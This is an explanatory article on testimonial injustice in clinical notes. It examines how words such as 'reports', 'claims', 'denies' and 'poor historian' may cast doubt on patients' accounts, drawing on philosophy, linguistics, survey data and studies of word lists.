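# Testimonial injustice in clinical notes: how evidential and judgment words can cast doubt on what patients report

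## What is testimonial injustice, and why might a medical note contain it?

Testimonial injustice is the wrong a speaker suffers when a listener, out of prejudice, gives them too little credibility. The term comes from philosophy, where epistemology (the study of knowledge) overlaps with ethics. Since 2021 medical researchers have applied it to clinical notes, which are clinicians' written records of their encounters with patients. A clinician can write that a patient "has a headache", "reports a headache" or "claims to have a headache", and the choice affects how far the writer vouches for the headache. Researchers have counted such words in large collections of notes, and in the United States they have found most of them more often in notes about Black patients than in notes about White patients. They find the words with tools from linguistics, which has its own terms for the ways people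 attribute or hedge a statement, and draw on philosophy for the accusation that some patients are believed less than they deserve.

### The clinical note

Doctors, nurse practitioners, physician assistants, nurses and therapists all write clinical notes in the patient's electronic health record. In teaching hospitals, doctors in training write many of them. A typical doctor's note opens with the history, which covers what brought the patient in, when the trouble began, what makes it worse and which drugs the patient takes. Nearly all of this comes from the patient or a relative. The note then records what the clinician saw, felt, heard or measured, such as blood pressure, lung sounds and laboratory results, followed by the diagnosis the clinician favors and the plan. Medical students learn this order as SOAP, for subjective, objective, assessment and plan, with the patient's own account under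 "subjective".

The label "subjective" makes some sense, since no instrument measures nausea. For the same reason, the subjective part of a note matters a great deal. Many migraines, and many kinds of pain, don't show up on a scan or blood test, so a doctor who does not believe the patient's description has little else to go on.

The next clinician on shift reads a patient's notes, and so do specialists who take referrals and emergency doctors who have never met the patient. Billing staff turn the notes into codes for insurers. After a bad outcome, lawyers go through them line by line.

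For a long time patients seldom read their clinical notes. The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 gave patients a right to copies, but providers could charge a fee and usually had thirty days to comply. Since April 5, 2021, federal rules under the 21st Century Cures Act have required health care providers to give patients immediate electronic access to their notes on request. A clinician may withhold a note if doing so will substantially reduce a risk of harm to the patient or someone else, for example when a violent partner might read it, but the provider has to justify the decision. In Sweden, the Uppsala region opened notes to adult patients in 2012, despite objections so strong that opponents reported the project to nine authorities. By the end of 2018 every Swedish region had followed.

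Doctors who dislike letting patients read their notes mostly predict that patients will be confused and anxious. In 2020, one British physician worried instead that doctors would stop recording some things for fear of upsetting people, including mismatches between a patient's symptoms and the signs found on examination. Descriptions of such mismatches are one place where doubt about a patient's account gets into a note.

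### Fricker's account

In *Testimonial Injustice*, a chapter of her book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) uses "testimony" to mean any spoken or written exchange, in or out of court, in which one person can pass knowledge to another. Whoever receives testimony has to judge how far to believe it, usually on the spot and with the help of stereotypes about the kind of person speaking. Fricker doesn't object to this in itself, because some stereotypes are reliable and nobody has time to investigate every speaker. She asks only that hearers match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that what the speaker says is true.

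Hearers can give a speaker too much credibility or too little. Fricker's example of too much is an overworked general practitioner whose patients ask him questions that call for a specialist. He cannot explain the limits of his knowledge without shaking their confidence in him. This is a burden, but Fricker does not think it wrongs him, since nobody has slighted him as a source of knowledge. She allows one exception, for a person whom a lifetime of undue deference turns into an arrogant fool. Apart from that case, testimonial injustice requires a credibility deficit, which means that the hearer believes the speaker less than the speaker's evidence and reliability warrant.

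A credibility deficit alone is not enough for testimonial injustice either. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up a new acquaintance online, finds him listed under medical sciences, assumes he is a medic, and so gives little weight to his opinions on moral philosophy. In fact he is an ethicist with a post in a medical department. Fricker does not call this honest mistake an injustice, even in a second version where the web search was very careless. Similarly, if a doctor disbelieves a patient's correct account of her prescriptions because the pharmacy's list is out of date, the patient has not suffered testimonial injustice on Fricker's account.

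Testimonial injustice requires prejudice. Fricker's main illustration is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, Harper Lee's novel of 1930s Alabama, in which a white girl falsely accuses a Black man, Tom Robinson, of rape. The defense proves that the girl's attacker led with his left fist and that Robinson's left arm is disabled, but the all-white jury convicts him. Fricker argues that the jurors sincerely believe he is guilty, because racial stereotypes have shaped how they perceive him as a witness.

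That detail matters for medicine because the researchers who brought the concept to clinical notes suspect unconscious bias far more than malice. Fricker argues that shared images of social groups can influence even people who do not believe in them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* recounts her example of a feminist who believes in the equality of the sexes but still has negative attitudes toward women who run for office. In the same way, a clinician who sincerely rejects racism could judge a Black patient's account of pain to be a little less credible than it is.

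A false generalization about a group is not always a prejudice. Fricker borrows the case of Solomon, a boy from a small rural community who grows up believing that women are worse than men at abstract thought and has never met evidence to the contrary. His belief is false but not irrational. If he keeps it after studying beside very capable women at university, he is prejudiced. Fricker defines a negative identity prejudice as a disparaging association with a social group that typically resists counter-evidence because of some ethically bad feeling about the group. This demanding standard depends on the hearer's motives and how the hearer responds to evidence over time, and an outsider can seldom observe either.

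Fricker also sorts cases by how many areas of life the prejudice affects. If the referees of a science journal have a dogmatic dislike of a certain research method, researchers who use it get less credibility than they should and may lose their careers, but the prejudice doesn't affect them in court or at the bank. Fricker calls this kind of injustice incidental. Racial prejudice affects a person at work, at school, in law and in politics, so she calls the testimonial injustices it produces systematic. She mainly wants to explain systematic injustice, and defines its central case as "identity-prejudicial credibility deficit", in which the speaker gets too little credibility because the hearer is prejudiced against people with the speaker's social identity. She calls an injustice persistent if it keeps recurring, whether or not it is systematic, and thinks the worst cases are both systematic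 and persistent, as Robinson's is.

To trust a speaker, we have to judge both their sincerity (whether they mean to tell the truth) and their competence (whether they can give an accurate account). Prejudice can distort either judgment. Robinson's jury thinks he is lying. In Fricker's other literary example, the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, but the fiancé's father dismisses this as female intuition. He believes she is sincere but thinks her feelings have made her judgment unreliable. In medicine, prejudice may lead a doctor to suspect a patient of inventing back pain to get opioids, or to accept that a patient's chest feels tight but put it down to nerves.

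On Fricker's account, the primary harm of testimonial injustice is that the hearer wrongs the speaker as a knower. Giving knowledge to others is bound up with the capacity to reason, so a hearer who denies a person that standing denies something basic to being human. A patient can therefore suffer the injustice even when the doctor orders the right test. Fricker treats the more obvious, practical harms as secondary. Robinson goes to prison and dies there, and a patient whose doctor does not believe her may go without a test or a drug she needs. Another secondary harm develops more slowly, as people who are repeatedly disbelieved may lose confidence in their own judgment and let go of things they knew.

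Fricker distinguishes testimonial injustice from hermeneutical injustice, which people suffer when their society lacks the shared concepts they need to make sense of an experience. For example, women who were sexually harassed suffered hermeneutical injustice before sexual harassment had a name.

### Why illness might invite disbelief

Fricker's leading examples involve race and gender. In *Epistemic Injustice and Illness*, the philosophers Kidd and Carel (2016) argue that illness exposes people to the same treatment. They begin with a 1984 study of 74 recorded office visits. Doctors let the patient finish an opening statement of concerns in only 17 visits, and the first interruption came an average of eighteen seconds after the patient began to speak.

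Their argument has two parts, and the first concerns stereotypes. People tend to picture the sick as confused, fragile or overwrought, too frightened of death to think straight, or too absorbed in their condition to describe it accurately. Kidd and Carel mention "the moaner" and "the drama queen" as familiar types. These stereotypes cast doubt on patients' competence more than their sincerity, and they are hard to shake off because a clinician can explain away a lucid and accurate patient as someone having a good day.

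The second part concerns the way health care runs. Consultations are short, shifts change, and standard protocols leave patients little room to add anything beyond the expected answers. Clinicians ask about symptoms and side effects but give much less weight to what patients know about living with the disease. Kidd and Carel draw on the philosopher Christopher Hookway's idea that prejudice can rule out a whole class of people as judges of what is relevant, before anyone has assessed a particular statement. For example, a patient may be intensely concerned about incontinence, but the doctor regards it as medically minor and so treats the patient's report as irrelevant.

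On Fricker's definition, hurry alone cannot produce testimonial injustice, because a doctor who cuts every patient short is not acting on prejudice against any of them. Kidd and Carel suggest that clinicians who do not assess each patient's reliability individually fall back on stereotypes, often without noticing, and that the routines of modern medicine entrench the habit. Much of their evidence consists of patient complaints made over several decades, and a complaint that a doctor did not listen is not enough to establish whether the cause was prejudice or time pressure.

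They acknowledge that dementia, psychosis and some brain injuries make people less reliable, and that doctors often understand a disease better than the person who has it. But they say neither fact justifies treating a patient as a poor source on everything. They consider only chronic bodily illness and leave mental illness, acute illness and sick children for later work.

Chronic pain fits their description well because the patient's word is often the only evidence for it. One participant in a recent interview study, *I just don't want to take up people's time*, had managed pain successfully with medication for ten years until clinicians withdrew the drugs in response to the opioid crisis. "I was disbelieved and dismissed," the participant said. People with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain and in the United States mostly affects Black people,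 frequently describe the same suspicion. They face stereotypes about both pain patients and race.

### What patients say about being believed

In focus groups about respect in medical care, African American participants overwhelmingly named being taken seriously and believed as a core part of respect. The theme never came up in the groups with White participants. Focus groups are too small to yield percentages, and the theme's absence could have several explanations, but the most likely is that people whose word doctors usually accept do not think of asking to be believed.

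*African American experiences in healthcare* reports similar accounts from sixty African American adults in nine groups divided by gender. Participants, especially women, perceived discrimination when they felt that clinicians had discredited their symptoms.

In August and September 2020 the health research organization KFF and the news site The Undefeated surveyed 1,769 adults, 777 of them Black. According to Andscape's *New poll shows Black Americans put far less trust in doctors*, 22 percent of Black adults and 17 percent of White adults said that a health care provider had not believed they were telling the truth. The gap was a little wider for people who said a provider had refused them a test or treatment they thought they needed (19 against 12 percent). These differences are modest, and the poll had a margin of error of five points for Black respondents. The figure for White adults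 also shows that disbelief is a common complaint in both groups. Black and White respondents were about equally likely to say that a provider had talked down to them or treated them without respect (22 and 23 percent), so a general readiness among Black respondents to report bad treatment is a less likely explanation for the other gaps.

One woman in the same article, Adrian Hopson, a law firm clerk in Alabama, went to a doctor with painful periods that lasted more than a month. She had a procedure that did not help, and when she came back in pain, a nurse told her that she was going to be in pain. A second doctor operated and solved the problem. Looking back on the first response, Hopson was still unsure whether the staff thought she misunderstood her own body or suspected her of lying. Patients often cannot tell whether a doctor doubts their competence, as in Hopson's first explanation,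 or their sincerity, as in her second.

Later surveys show a similar pattern. KBIA (2023), a public radio station in Missouri, reported on a KFF survey of nearly 6,300 adults, most of whom described their recent visits as respectful most of the time. White adults reported bad interactions, such as a provider not listening, far less often than Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American adults did. *Racial and ethnic disparities in perceived health and barriers to care* reports that, among adults with hip osteoarthritis, 9.5 percent of Black patients and 3.6 percent of White patients felt at least sometimes that their doctor did not listen. These surveys measure what patients perceived. They cannot show what the doctor believed or whether the doctor had good reason for doubt. That is a large part of the appeal of clinical notes, which preserve the clinician's side of the encounter in the clinician's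 own words.

### Testimony at second hand

A clinical note involves two acts of testimony. The patient tells the clinician something, and the clinician then tells whoever reads the record. The clinician's wording passes on what the patient said and can also convey how much of it the clinician believed.

Readers of a clinical note are badly placed to check whether the doubt it casts on a patient is justified. Robinson's jurors could at least watch him answer questions. A specialist reading a referral, or a night doctor skimming the record before deciding on pain relief, may form a first opinion of the patient before the patient has spoken. Some readers, such as a consultant asked for written advice or an insurer's reviewer, will never hear the patient at all. All of them rely mostly on the wording of a colleague they generally have good reason to trust.

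A credibility deficit can spread through a medical note without any further prejudice. Suppose one clinician doubts a patient because of the patient's race and writes a history that conveys this doubt. A second clinician, who has no such bias, reads it and adopts the doubt in good faith. On Fricker's account, the second clinician has probably made only an innocent error, even though the patient has been disbelieved again.

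Clinicians also often copy passages from old notes into new ones, so a phrase that casts doubt on a patient's account can keep reappearing for years after the visit. Patients can argue with a doctor who disbelieves them in person, but they usually don't know how that doctor worded their account for the next one. Patients in the United States have, however, been able to read their notes since 2021.

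## What are evidential and judgment words?

An evidential word attributes a statement to a source without confirming that it is true. In clinical notes the usual ones are "reports", "says", "denies" and "per patient". A judgment word, such as "claims" or "insists", casts doubt on the patient's account more directly. Medical researchers based these categories on two ideas from linguistics, evidentiality and epistemic modality, and different teams have classified the same words differently.

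### Source and certainty

Evidentiality is the marking of how a speaker knows something. Some languages mark it with grammar. In Tariana, a language of the Amazon, a speaker who says that José has played football picks a verb ending that shows whether the speaker saw it, heard it, inferred it, assumed it or learned it from someone else (AnderBois, 2014, *On the exceptional status of reportative evidentials*). At least a quarter of recorded languages have such markers, according to Mahr and Csibra (2021) in *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability*. English does not, so English speakers who want to give their source add words like "I saw that" or "the nurse told me".

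Epistemic modality marks how certain a speaker is, with words such as "definitely", "maybe" and "must". It overlaps with evidentiality because people who name a weak source usually sound less sure. Some linguists therefore define an evidential as a marker of both source and reliability, while others define it by source alone. Mahr and Csibra describe one way to distinguish the two, in which an evidential gives the source and only implies a degree of certainty, while an epistemic modal gives the degree of certainty and only implies the source.

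Under the narrow definition of evidentials, "reports" in "the patient reports a headache" gives the source of the information, and any doubt is the reader's inference. Under the broad definition, the word also conveys a judgment about reliability. In *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, a study of hospital admission notes, Lee, Aysola and colleagues (2024) group evidentials and judgment words under "epistemic stance" and call them all "doubt language". That name assumes that evidentials themselves express doubt, which is still disputed.

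### What the writer vouches for

Someone who states something as fact takes responsibility for its truth. If a doctor writes "The headache started yesterday" and it started last week, the doctor has made an error. "The patient reports that the headache started yesterday" is accurate as long as the patient said so. Clinicians whose notes a lawyer may read therefore have a reason to prefer the second version, whatever they think of the patient.

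Mahr and Csibra tested whether listeners keep track of this kind of commitment. In their first experiment, 427 participants read about everyday situations in which two people gave contradictory accounts. In one, two brothers tell a basketball fan about a game he or she missed. One says the Lakers won 105 to 92, and the other says they won by two points. Each account began with "I saw that" or "Somebody told me that", or had no stated source. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how much they believed each speaker. Then they learned that both were wrong and rated how much they blamed each for misleading them.

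On average, participants believed the second-hand version 1.73 points less than the bare statement, and blamed its speaker 1.54 points less. Adding "I saw that" raised belief by only 0.25 points over the bare statement, which did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. Their later experiments suggest this is because people often assume a bare statement about a particular event is first-hand.

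These are large drops, but "the patient reports" probably has a smaller effect. "Somebody" is anonymous, whereas a patient is the best witness to when her own headache began. Mahr and Csibra allow that the usual preference for first-hand information may not hold when the speaker names a specific source. Their participants also compared two accounts that could not both be true, which made any difference in sourcing stand out. Readers of a clinical note also already know that the doctor did not feel the headache.

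Many English verbs can introduce a source. Simons (2007), in *Observations on embedding verbs, evidentiality, and presupposition*, shows that the clause after such a verb often carries the main point. Suppose someone asks where Harriet was yesterday and gets the answer "Henry discovered that she had a job interview at Princeton". The interview answers the question, and Henry is mentioned only as the source. Similarly, a doctor who writes "the patient reports that the headache started yesterday" is normally telling colleagues about the headache and mentioning the patient as the source.

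Talmina and Rawlins (2021), in *Evidential meaning of English clause-embedding verbs*, ran two large experiments in which people judged how acceptable sentences were when verbs were used as evidentials. Non-factive verbs such as "think", which do not presuppose that the following clause is true, worked best. Strongly factive verbs, which normally do, could also be acceptable in the right context. "Reports", "states" and "claims" are all non-factive, so this distinction cannot explain why "claims" sounds more suspicious than "reports". The experiments do not rank the two verbs either, because they measured which sentences people accept, not how far readers believe them.

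### One headache in nine wordings

If a patient says her headache started yesterday and her doctor writes "The headache started yesterday", the doctor vouches for both the pain and the date. Readers know the information came from the patient, so writing it this way amounts to accepting her word, without questioning her sincerity or competence. But the sentence doesn't show that her memory is the only evidence for the date, which can matter if the treatment depends on when the headache started.

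A doctor who writes "The patient reports that the headache started yesterday" vouches only for what the patient said. The wording doesn't question her sincerity or competence, although a reader looking for doubt could read it in. Small changes in grammar alter how much the doctor attributes to her. Here "the headache" still sounds like an established fact, and only the date rests on her word. In "Reports a headache since yesterday", both the headache and its timing rest on her word.

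"States" works the same way as "reports" but is more formal. English speakers often meet it in police reports and witness statements, which may be why some readers hear suspicion in it. *Beyond Words* proposes a classroom exercise in which medical students compare a patient who comes in "with 10/10 pain" and one "stating he has 10/10 pain". According to the exercise, the first wording presents the pain as a fact and the second as a subjective and even suspicious account. But the first wording doesn't attribute the pain to the patient's account, so the suspicion could come from attributing it at all rather than from "stating" in particular.

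A doctor who writes "claims" also vouches only for what the patient said. But the doctor could have written "says" or "reports", so readers usually infer that the doctor has some reason to think the statement is false. "Claims" therefore mainly casts doubt on the patient's sincerity. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient who "claims" she took her insulin, where the verb conveys low certainty that she did.

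They class "believes" with "claims," but it casts a different sort of doubt. "The patient believes the headache started yesterday" implies that she is sincere but leaves open whether she is right, so it questions her competence. Marge Sherwood faces this kind of doubt in Fricker's examples, whereas "claims" casts the kind that Tom Robinson faces.

"Insists" implies that somebody challenged the patient and she stuck to her account. A reader may suppose, for example, that the triage nurse wrote down a different date and that the doctor finds the nurse's version more likely. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025) classifies "insists" as questioning sincerity, though a patient who insists on the wrong date may have misremembered it. The paper also distinguishes two uses of the word. "He insists he has stopped drinking" counts as credibility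 language, but "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist" does not, because it portrays the patient as demanding without questioning his honesty.

In "The patient is adamant that the headache started yesterday," the doctor reports both what the patient said and how forcefully she said it, and a reader may infer that she was argumentative as well as wrong. Beach and colleagues also classify "adamant" as a word that casts doubt on sincerity, but it can cast doubt on competence instead. *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* (Park, Saha and colleagues, 2021) quotes a note about a man who was "adamant" that he did not have prostate cancer because his bowels were working fine. The doctor evidently thinks the man believes this but reasons badly.

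"Apparently the headache started yesterday" does not identify who reported the headache. The doctor may have learned this from the patient, her husband or the ambulance crew, so the note does not even establish that the patient said it. "Apparently" is an evidential adverb, a type of word Kemp examines in *When English complement clauses meet evidential adverbs*. In conversation it often means only "so I hear", but it can also convey disbelief. Park and colleagues read it as disbelief in a note that begins "apparently he was sitting at home on the floor feeling fine" and then describes a sudden attack of fatigue. A reader who notices the doubt cannot tell whether the doctor suspects the patient of lying or of being confused.

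Finally, the doctor can put a single word in quotation marks and write that the patient's "headache" started yesterday. The doctor is then vouching for "headache" only as the patient's own term. A reader may infer that the patient has misnamed what she feels, which casts doubt on her competence, or that she has no pain, which casts doubt on her sincerity. Quotation marks around "yesterday" would instead cast doubt on the date. Park and colleagues give the example of a woman who takes albuterol, an inhaled drug that opens the airways, for "chronic bronchitis". They think the quotation marks cast doubt on both the diagnosis and the woman, who comes across as mistaken about her own illness.

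Quotation marks can also be a courtesy. Medical training encourages students to quote patients so that the record keeps the patient's voice, and some phrases are worth quoting exactly. For example, "the worst headache of my life" can be a sign of bleeding around the brain.

### "Denies", "complains of" and "endorses"

In everyday English, people who deny something are usually answering an accusation. In a clinical note, "denies chest pain" means that the clinician asked about chest pain and the patient said no. This helps the next doctor, because the absence of a symptom can help rule out a disease, and "denies" shows that somebody asked. The word tends to regain its everyday sense when the question is about something people hide. "Denies fever" sounds routine, but "denies alcohol use" can sound as though the doctor doubts the patient, and readers can't tell from the wording alone whether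 the doctor does. An adverb can make the doubt clear, as in "he adamantly denied smoking", which Beach and colleagues count as undermining the patient's credibility.

"Complains of" comes from "chief complaint", the traditional name for the patient's main reason for the visit. A doctor who writes "complains of headache" means that the patient has a headache and brought it up. Outside medicine, complaining is close to grumbling, and a patient who already fears that her doctor sees her as one of the "moaners" Kidd and Carel describe may well read it that way. Lee and colleagues note that clinicians have used "denies" and "complains" for nearly 200 years, so most doctors likely intend no judgment by these words, but a patient who reads her notes at home probably doesn't know about the habit.

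"Endorses" is the counterpart of "denies" and means that the patient said yes. Lay readers are likely to misunderstand it, because in ordinary English to endorse something is to support it. A patient who "endorses suicidal thoughts" has told the doctor that they have them. Lee and colleagues quote a note about a man who "does not drink regularly but endorses binging". As with "reports" and "denies", a doctor who writes "endorses" vouches only that the patient gave that answer.

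### "Poor historian" and "good historian"

In a clinical note, the "historian" is the patient, who supplies the history. A "poor historian" is a patient who, in the clinician's view, cannot give a clear or reliable account, so the label casts doubt on the patient's competence. Beach and colleagues also count "unreliable", "challenging", "limited" and "inconsistent" historians as language that undermines a patient's credibility, and "good", "very good", "excellent", "reliable" and "detailed" historians as language that supports it.

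The verb "claims" casts doubt on one statement, but the label "poor historian" casts doubt on everything the patient said, including the date of the headache, the drugs she takes and the allergies she listed. Kidd and Carel object to treating ill people as poor sources on every subject, and their objection applies more to this label than to any verb.

Still, the label "poor historian" is sometimes fair. A patient with delirium may not know what day it is, and the next doctor needs to know that and to call the family. But the label gives no reason. A doctor may use it for a confused patient, a deaf patient without a hearing aid, or a patient whom the doctor kept interrupting, though only the first has a problem with memory or thinking.

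"Good historian" has the opposite effect. A doctor who writes it vouches for the patient's reliability, so a reader can trust the whole history more.

Other researchers do not always treat the label "poor historian" as a matter of credibility. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* puts it among labels that come from stereotypes, and lists doubts about the patient's credibility separately.

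### The published lists

The largest studies of doubt in clinical notes are based on three word lists. Beach and colleagues made an early list for a 2021 study of one internal medicine clinic. They read notes to find candidate words, then checked 100 uses of each evidential and dropped "feels" because too many of its uses did not attribute anything to the patient. Lee and colleagues began with 62 terms from experts and the linguistics literature, found 33 of them in a public database of intensive care records, and kept the 13 that passed a similar check. The third list comes from a 2025 study by Beach and several of the same colleagues.

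| Kind of wording | 2021 clinic study | Lee and colleagues, 2024 | Beach and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidentials | complains of, denies, endorses, notes, reports, says, tells me | complains, denies, endorses, notes, reports, says, **states**, describes, mentions, per patient, according to | left out |
| Words that question the account more directly | adamant, apparently, claims, insists, **states** ("judgment words") | believes, claims ("epistemic modality") | adamant, claims, insists, drug-seeking or narcotic-seeking, malingering, secondary gain ("sincerity") |
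| Quotation marks | counted | left out | left out |
| Labels for the patient as historian | left out | left out | poor, unreliable, limited and similar; good, reliable, detailed and similar |

Malingering means faking or exaggerating illness for some benefit. "Secondary gain" is the benefit itself, such as time off work or a prescription.

"Claims" is the only word that all three teams treat as a direct expression of doubt. "States" is a judgment word in the 2021 list and an evidential in the 2024 list, and Beach and colleagues had dropped it by 2025. This difference matters because Lee and colleagues found "states" in about 21 percent of admission notes, against 0.3 percent for "claims". If the doctors in the 2021 clinic used these words at roughly similar rates, most of the judgment words in that study were probably "states", which another team considers no more doubtful than "says".

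Beach and colleagues left evidentials and quotation marks out of the 2025 list because clinicians often use them without expressing doubt. Andrews, Shah and Cheng (2023), in *Intersectionality and Testimonial Injustice in Medical Records*, used both the evidentials and the judgment words from the 2021 study. They described evidentials as agnostic about whether a statement is true, but in the next sentence wrote that a physician who uses these words is dismissing what the patient experiences. A writer cannot be both agnostic and dismissive about the same statement, and the 2021 study had described evidentials only as agnostic. Andrews and colleagues also added "exaggerate" to a list of negative words and "faking" to a list of stigmatizing ones, though both words concern whether the patient is telling the truth.

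### Doubt among other kinds of stigmatizing language

Credibility language overlaps with stigmatizing language, a wider class that includes any negative portrayal of patients. To develop their categories, Park and colleagues read 600 clinic notes in batches of 100 and marked every passage that seemed to carry an emotion, until a batch produced no new categories. They ended with five negative categories. "Questioning credibility" covers notes that imply disbelief of patients' accounts of their own experience or behavior. "Disapproval" covers notes that highlight patients' poor reasoning or self-care, and "stereotyping" covers quotation that draws attention to a patient's dialect or grammar, such as a lesion that "busted open". The other two are portraying the patient as difficult and stressing the doctor's authority, as in "I have instructed him to".

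Park and colleagues say that the categories often overlap, so one word can belong to several. "Adamant" appears in their examples of both disapproval and difficult patients, while Beach and colleagues classify it as a word about sincerity. Quotation marks appear under credibility, disapproval and stereotyping, so a program that counts them cannot distinguish doubt from mockery.

The study also found six positive categories, including compliments, approval and details about the patient as a person. Approval can support a patient's credibility, as when one doctor wrote that a patient was very knowledgeable about her medication. Some credibility language is therefore not stigmatizing, such as "good historian," which suggests that the patient's account is reliable.

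Later schemes keep a separate category for doubt but divide the rest differently. *Physician Attitudes Embedded Within Electronic Medical Records* (Murphy, Grajeda Martinez and colleagues, 2026) uses four categories of negative language, including questioning the patient's credibility. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses three: casting doubt on patients, blaming them and maligning their character. There is still no standard list of stigmatizing words, according to *Understanding Stigmatizing Language Lexicons* (2025), which compares four published lists.

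No word list can catch all doubt, because some of it comes from how a note arranges facts. Beach and colleagues give the example of a note that a patient "reports adherence to meds but doesn't know Lasix dosing" (Lasix is a diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed water). "Reports" is fairly neutral here, and the doubt comes from what follows "but". Park and colleagues found a note by a doctor who had read a patient the names of several invented drugs and recorded that she "reported" taking them. That note gives the next doctor good reason to check her medication list, but a program would count only the word "reported".

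## Does "the patient reports" express doubt?

"Denies" and "reports" each appeared in about 42 percent of the hospital admission notes that Lee and colleagues studied, while "claims" was rare. Findings about doubt in clinical notes therefore depend heavily on how researchers interpret the common words. If "the patient reports" expresses doubt, doctors doubt many of their patients in writing. If it only names the source, its frequency shows that doctors often attribute statements to patients, which nobody disputes.

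Some argue that "the patient reports" expresses doubt, and others argue that it doesn't. A single "reports" or "denies" is very weak evidence of doubt, but there is a serious argument that using such words habitually puts patients at a disadvantage.

### Patients "state", doctors "note"

The sociologist Renee Anspach made that argument decades before anyone counted these words by computer. In *Notes on the Sociology of Medical Discourse* (1989), she studied how doctors in training present cases to the senior doctors who evaluate them. She observed 50 presentations in two newborn intensive care units and an obstetrics and gynecology department, and analyzed 100 written summaries in detail.

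Anspach found that doctors "note", "observe" or "find" things, while patients "state", "report", "claim", "complain of", "admit" or "deny" them. She called the patients' verbs "account markers" because they mark what follows as somebody's account and not a fact. Doctors often presented test results without a human source, as in "angiography showed", although Anspach had watched them debate at length what an X-ray showed. She concluded that this language gives technology the most weight, the doctor's observations less and the patient's account the least. Medical schools officially teach the reverse, that the patient's history deserves more weight than the physical examination or the laboratory.

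Anspach objects to the contrast between how doctors write about patients' accounts and how they write about test results. "The patient reports pain" would not look weak if doctors also wrote "the radiologist reports a mass", but they usually write that the scan shows one.

Her best evidence is a correction in a resident's handwritten notes. The resident was presenting the case of a woman with vaginal bleeding whose gynecologist had assumed she had fibroids, skipped the Pap smear and removed her uterus, cutting through a cervical cancer he did not know about. The resident first wrote that the cervix "was noted to be closed" at the original examination, then crossed this out and wrote "described as" closed. So doctors do sometimes use attribution to distance themselves from a source they distrust. But this change suggests doubt because doctors usually pass on each other's findings as facts.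 They usually attribute what patients tell them, so "states" in a patient's history gives the reader much less reason to suspect doubt.

Another of Anspach's examples suggests how little "states" can mean. In 1984 a resident admitted a 21-year-old Black woman who was 32 weeks pregnant, and wrote that she "states that she has a known history of sickle cell trait", which means carrying one copy of the sickle cell gene. The same summary gives her son's sickle cell trait and her mother's sickle cell anemia as plain facts, though the resident presumably learned these from her too. Everyone whose mother has sickle cell anemia inherits at least one copy of the gene, so her mother's diagnosis confirmed what she said about herself. Habit is a much more likely explanation for "states" than doubt, because a doubtful resident would have had to believe her about her mother but not about something that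 followed from it.

When Anspach asked doctors about such phrases, some agreed with her reading and others said the style was just a quick way to pass on information. She replied that doctors often had an equally short alternative and that language can have effects nobody intends. Her reply reasonably defends her claim about what young doctors learn from the style about whose word counts, but it doesn't justify inferring from "reports" that a particular doctor disbelieved a particular patient. A style that gives every patient's word the least weight also cannot, by itself, be racial prejudice, though it fits Kidd and Carel's view that medicine undervalues what ill people know.

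Andrews and colleagues make the stronger inference by treating evidentials as dismissive. They define a fair record as one with none of their listed words, which would make "reports a headache" unfair to the patient. But they concede that a listed word may not cast doubt on anyone, and that few records would meet the standard. In practice, they count a patient as wronged only when the words appear at more than a tenth of the highest rate for any patient, a cutoff they call arbitrary. They would not need a cutoff if every evidential dismissed the patient.

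### What a note can lose without attribution

The researchers who first counted evidentials, in the 2021 clinic study, called them "not inherently disparaging" and said they might help clinical reasoning. Lee and colleagues, who use the label "doubt language", make similar concessions. Trainees learn the words from lectures, practice sessions with actors playing patients, and senior colleagues, and may use them to sound impartial. Many clinicians would find it hard to write a history without them, so the words need not reflect any attitude, conscious or unconscious.

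Lee and colleagues also suggest more neutral versions of several sentences from real notes, but some of these lose information that the next doctor needs. They replace "She reports taking all her medications" with "She took all her medications", which the doctor usually can't know. An honest patient can still forget a pill. If her blood pressure is high, the next doctor needs to decide whether to raise the dose or first check what she has been taking. The original sentence makes that question easier to notice.

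Another original sentence reads, "Per patient she has a history of atrial fibrillation though not recorded." Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, and doctors often treat it with blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding. The suggested version drops "per patient", so readers learn that the woman has the condition and that it isn't recorded, but not where that information came from.

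The riskiest replacement turns "Patient does not believe that hepatitis C is active" into "Patient does not have active hepatitis." This makes the patient's opinion read like a diagnosis. Only a blood test can settle whether the infection is active, and a doctor who relied on the replacement might never order one.

Lee and colleagues' examples show that a doctor who fully believes a patient can have good reasons to write "reports", though not every sentence needs such attribution.

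### Advice from advocates for abused patients

Some people trying to get domestic violence patients believed have asked doctors to attribute statements to the patient more often. In *Documenting Domestic Violence*, a US National Institute of Justice guide for health care providers, Isaac and Enos (2001) recommend writing "patient states" or "patient reports", or putting the patient's own words in quotation marks. They warn against "patient claims" and "patient alleges", which imply that the patient is unreliable. They also advise against simply writing "patient was kicked in abdomen", because it obscures who is speaking.

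Their advice follows from the rules of evidence. American courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning statements made outside the courtroom, but one exception covers "excited utterances", which people make during or soon after a shocking event while they are still agitated. Prosecutors can use such a statement even when the victim is unwilling to testify. For the statement to qualify, the medical record has to show that the patient was still reacting to the abuse when she made it. A note of her demeanor and of how much time had passed can establish this.

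Isaac and Enos worked with doctors, lawyers, judges and social workers to study the medical charts of 86 abused women in the Boston area, and based the guide on the results. Only 28 of more than 800 statements in the charts met all the conditions for an excited utterance. The others most often fell short because the clinician had not described the patient's demeanor, and many notes did not clearly identify her as the source. In those notes, leaving out "patient states" made the woman's account less useful to her.

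The full study, *Medical Records as Legal Evidence of Domestic Violence* (Isaac and Enos, 2000), explains the objection to "alleges", which is a legal term for something unproven that may not have happened. Similarly, if a patient has said that her husband hit her and the doctor writes "assailant", lawyers are likely to think the doctor doubts her. Isaac and Enos found that some clinicians, while trying to be neutral, used language that helped the abuser. Derogatory comments were rare, appearing five times in doctors' or nurses' notes and four times in social work or psychiatry notes.

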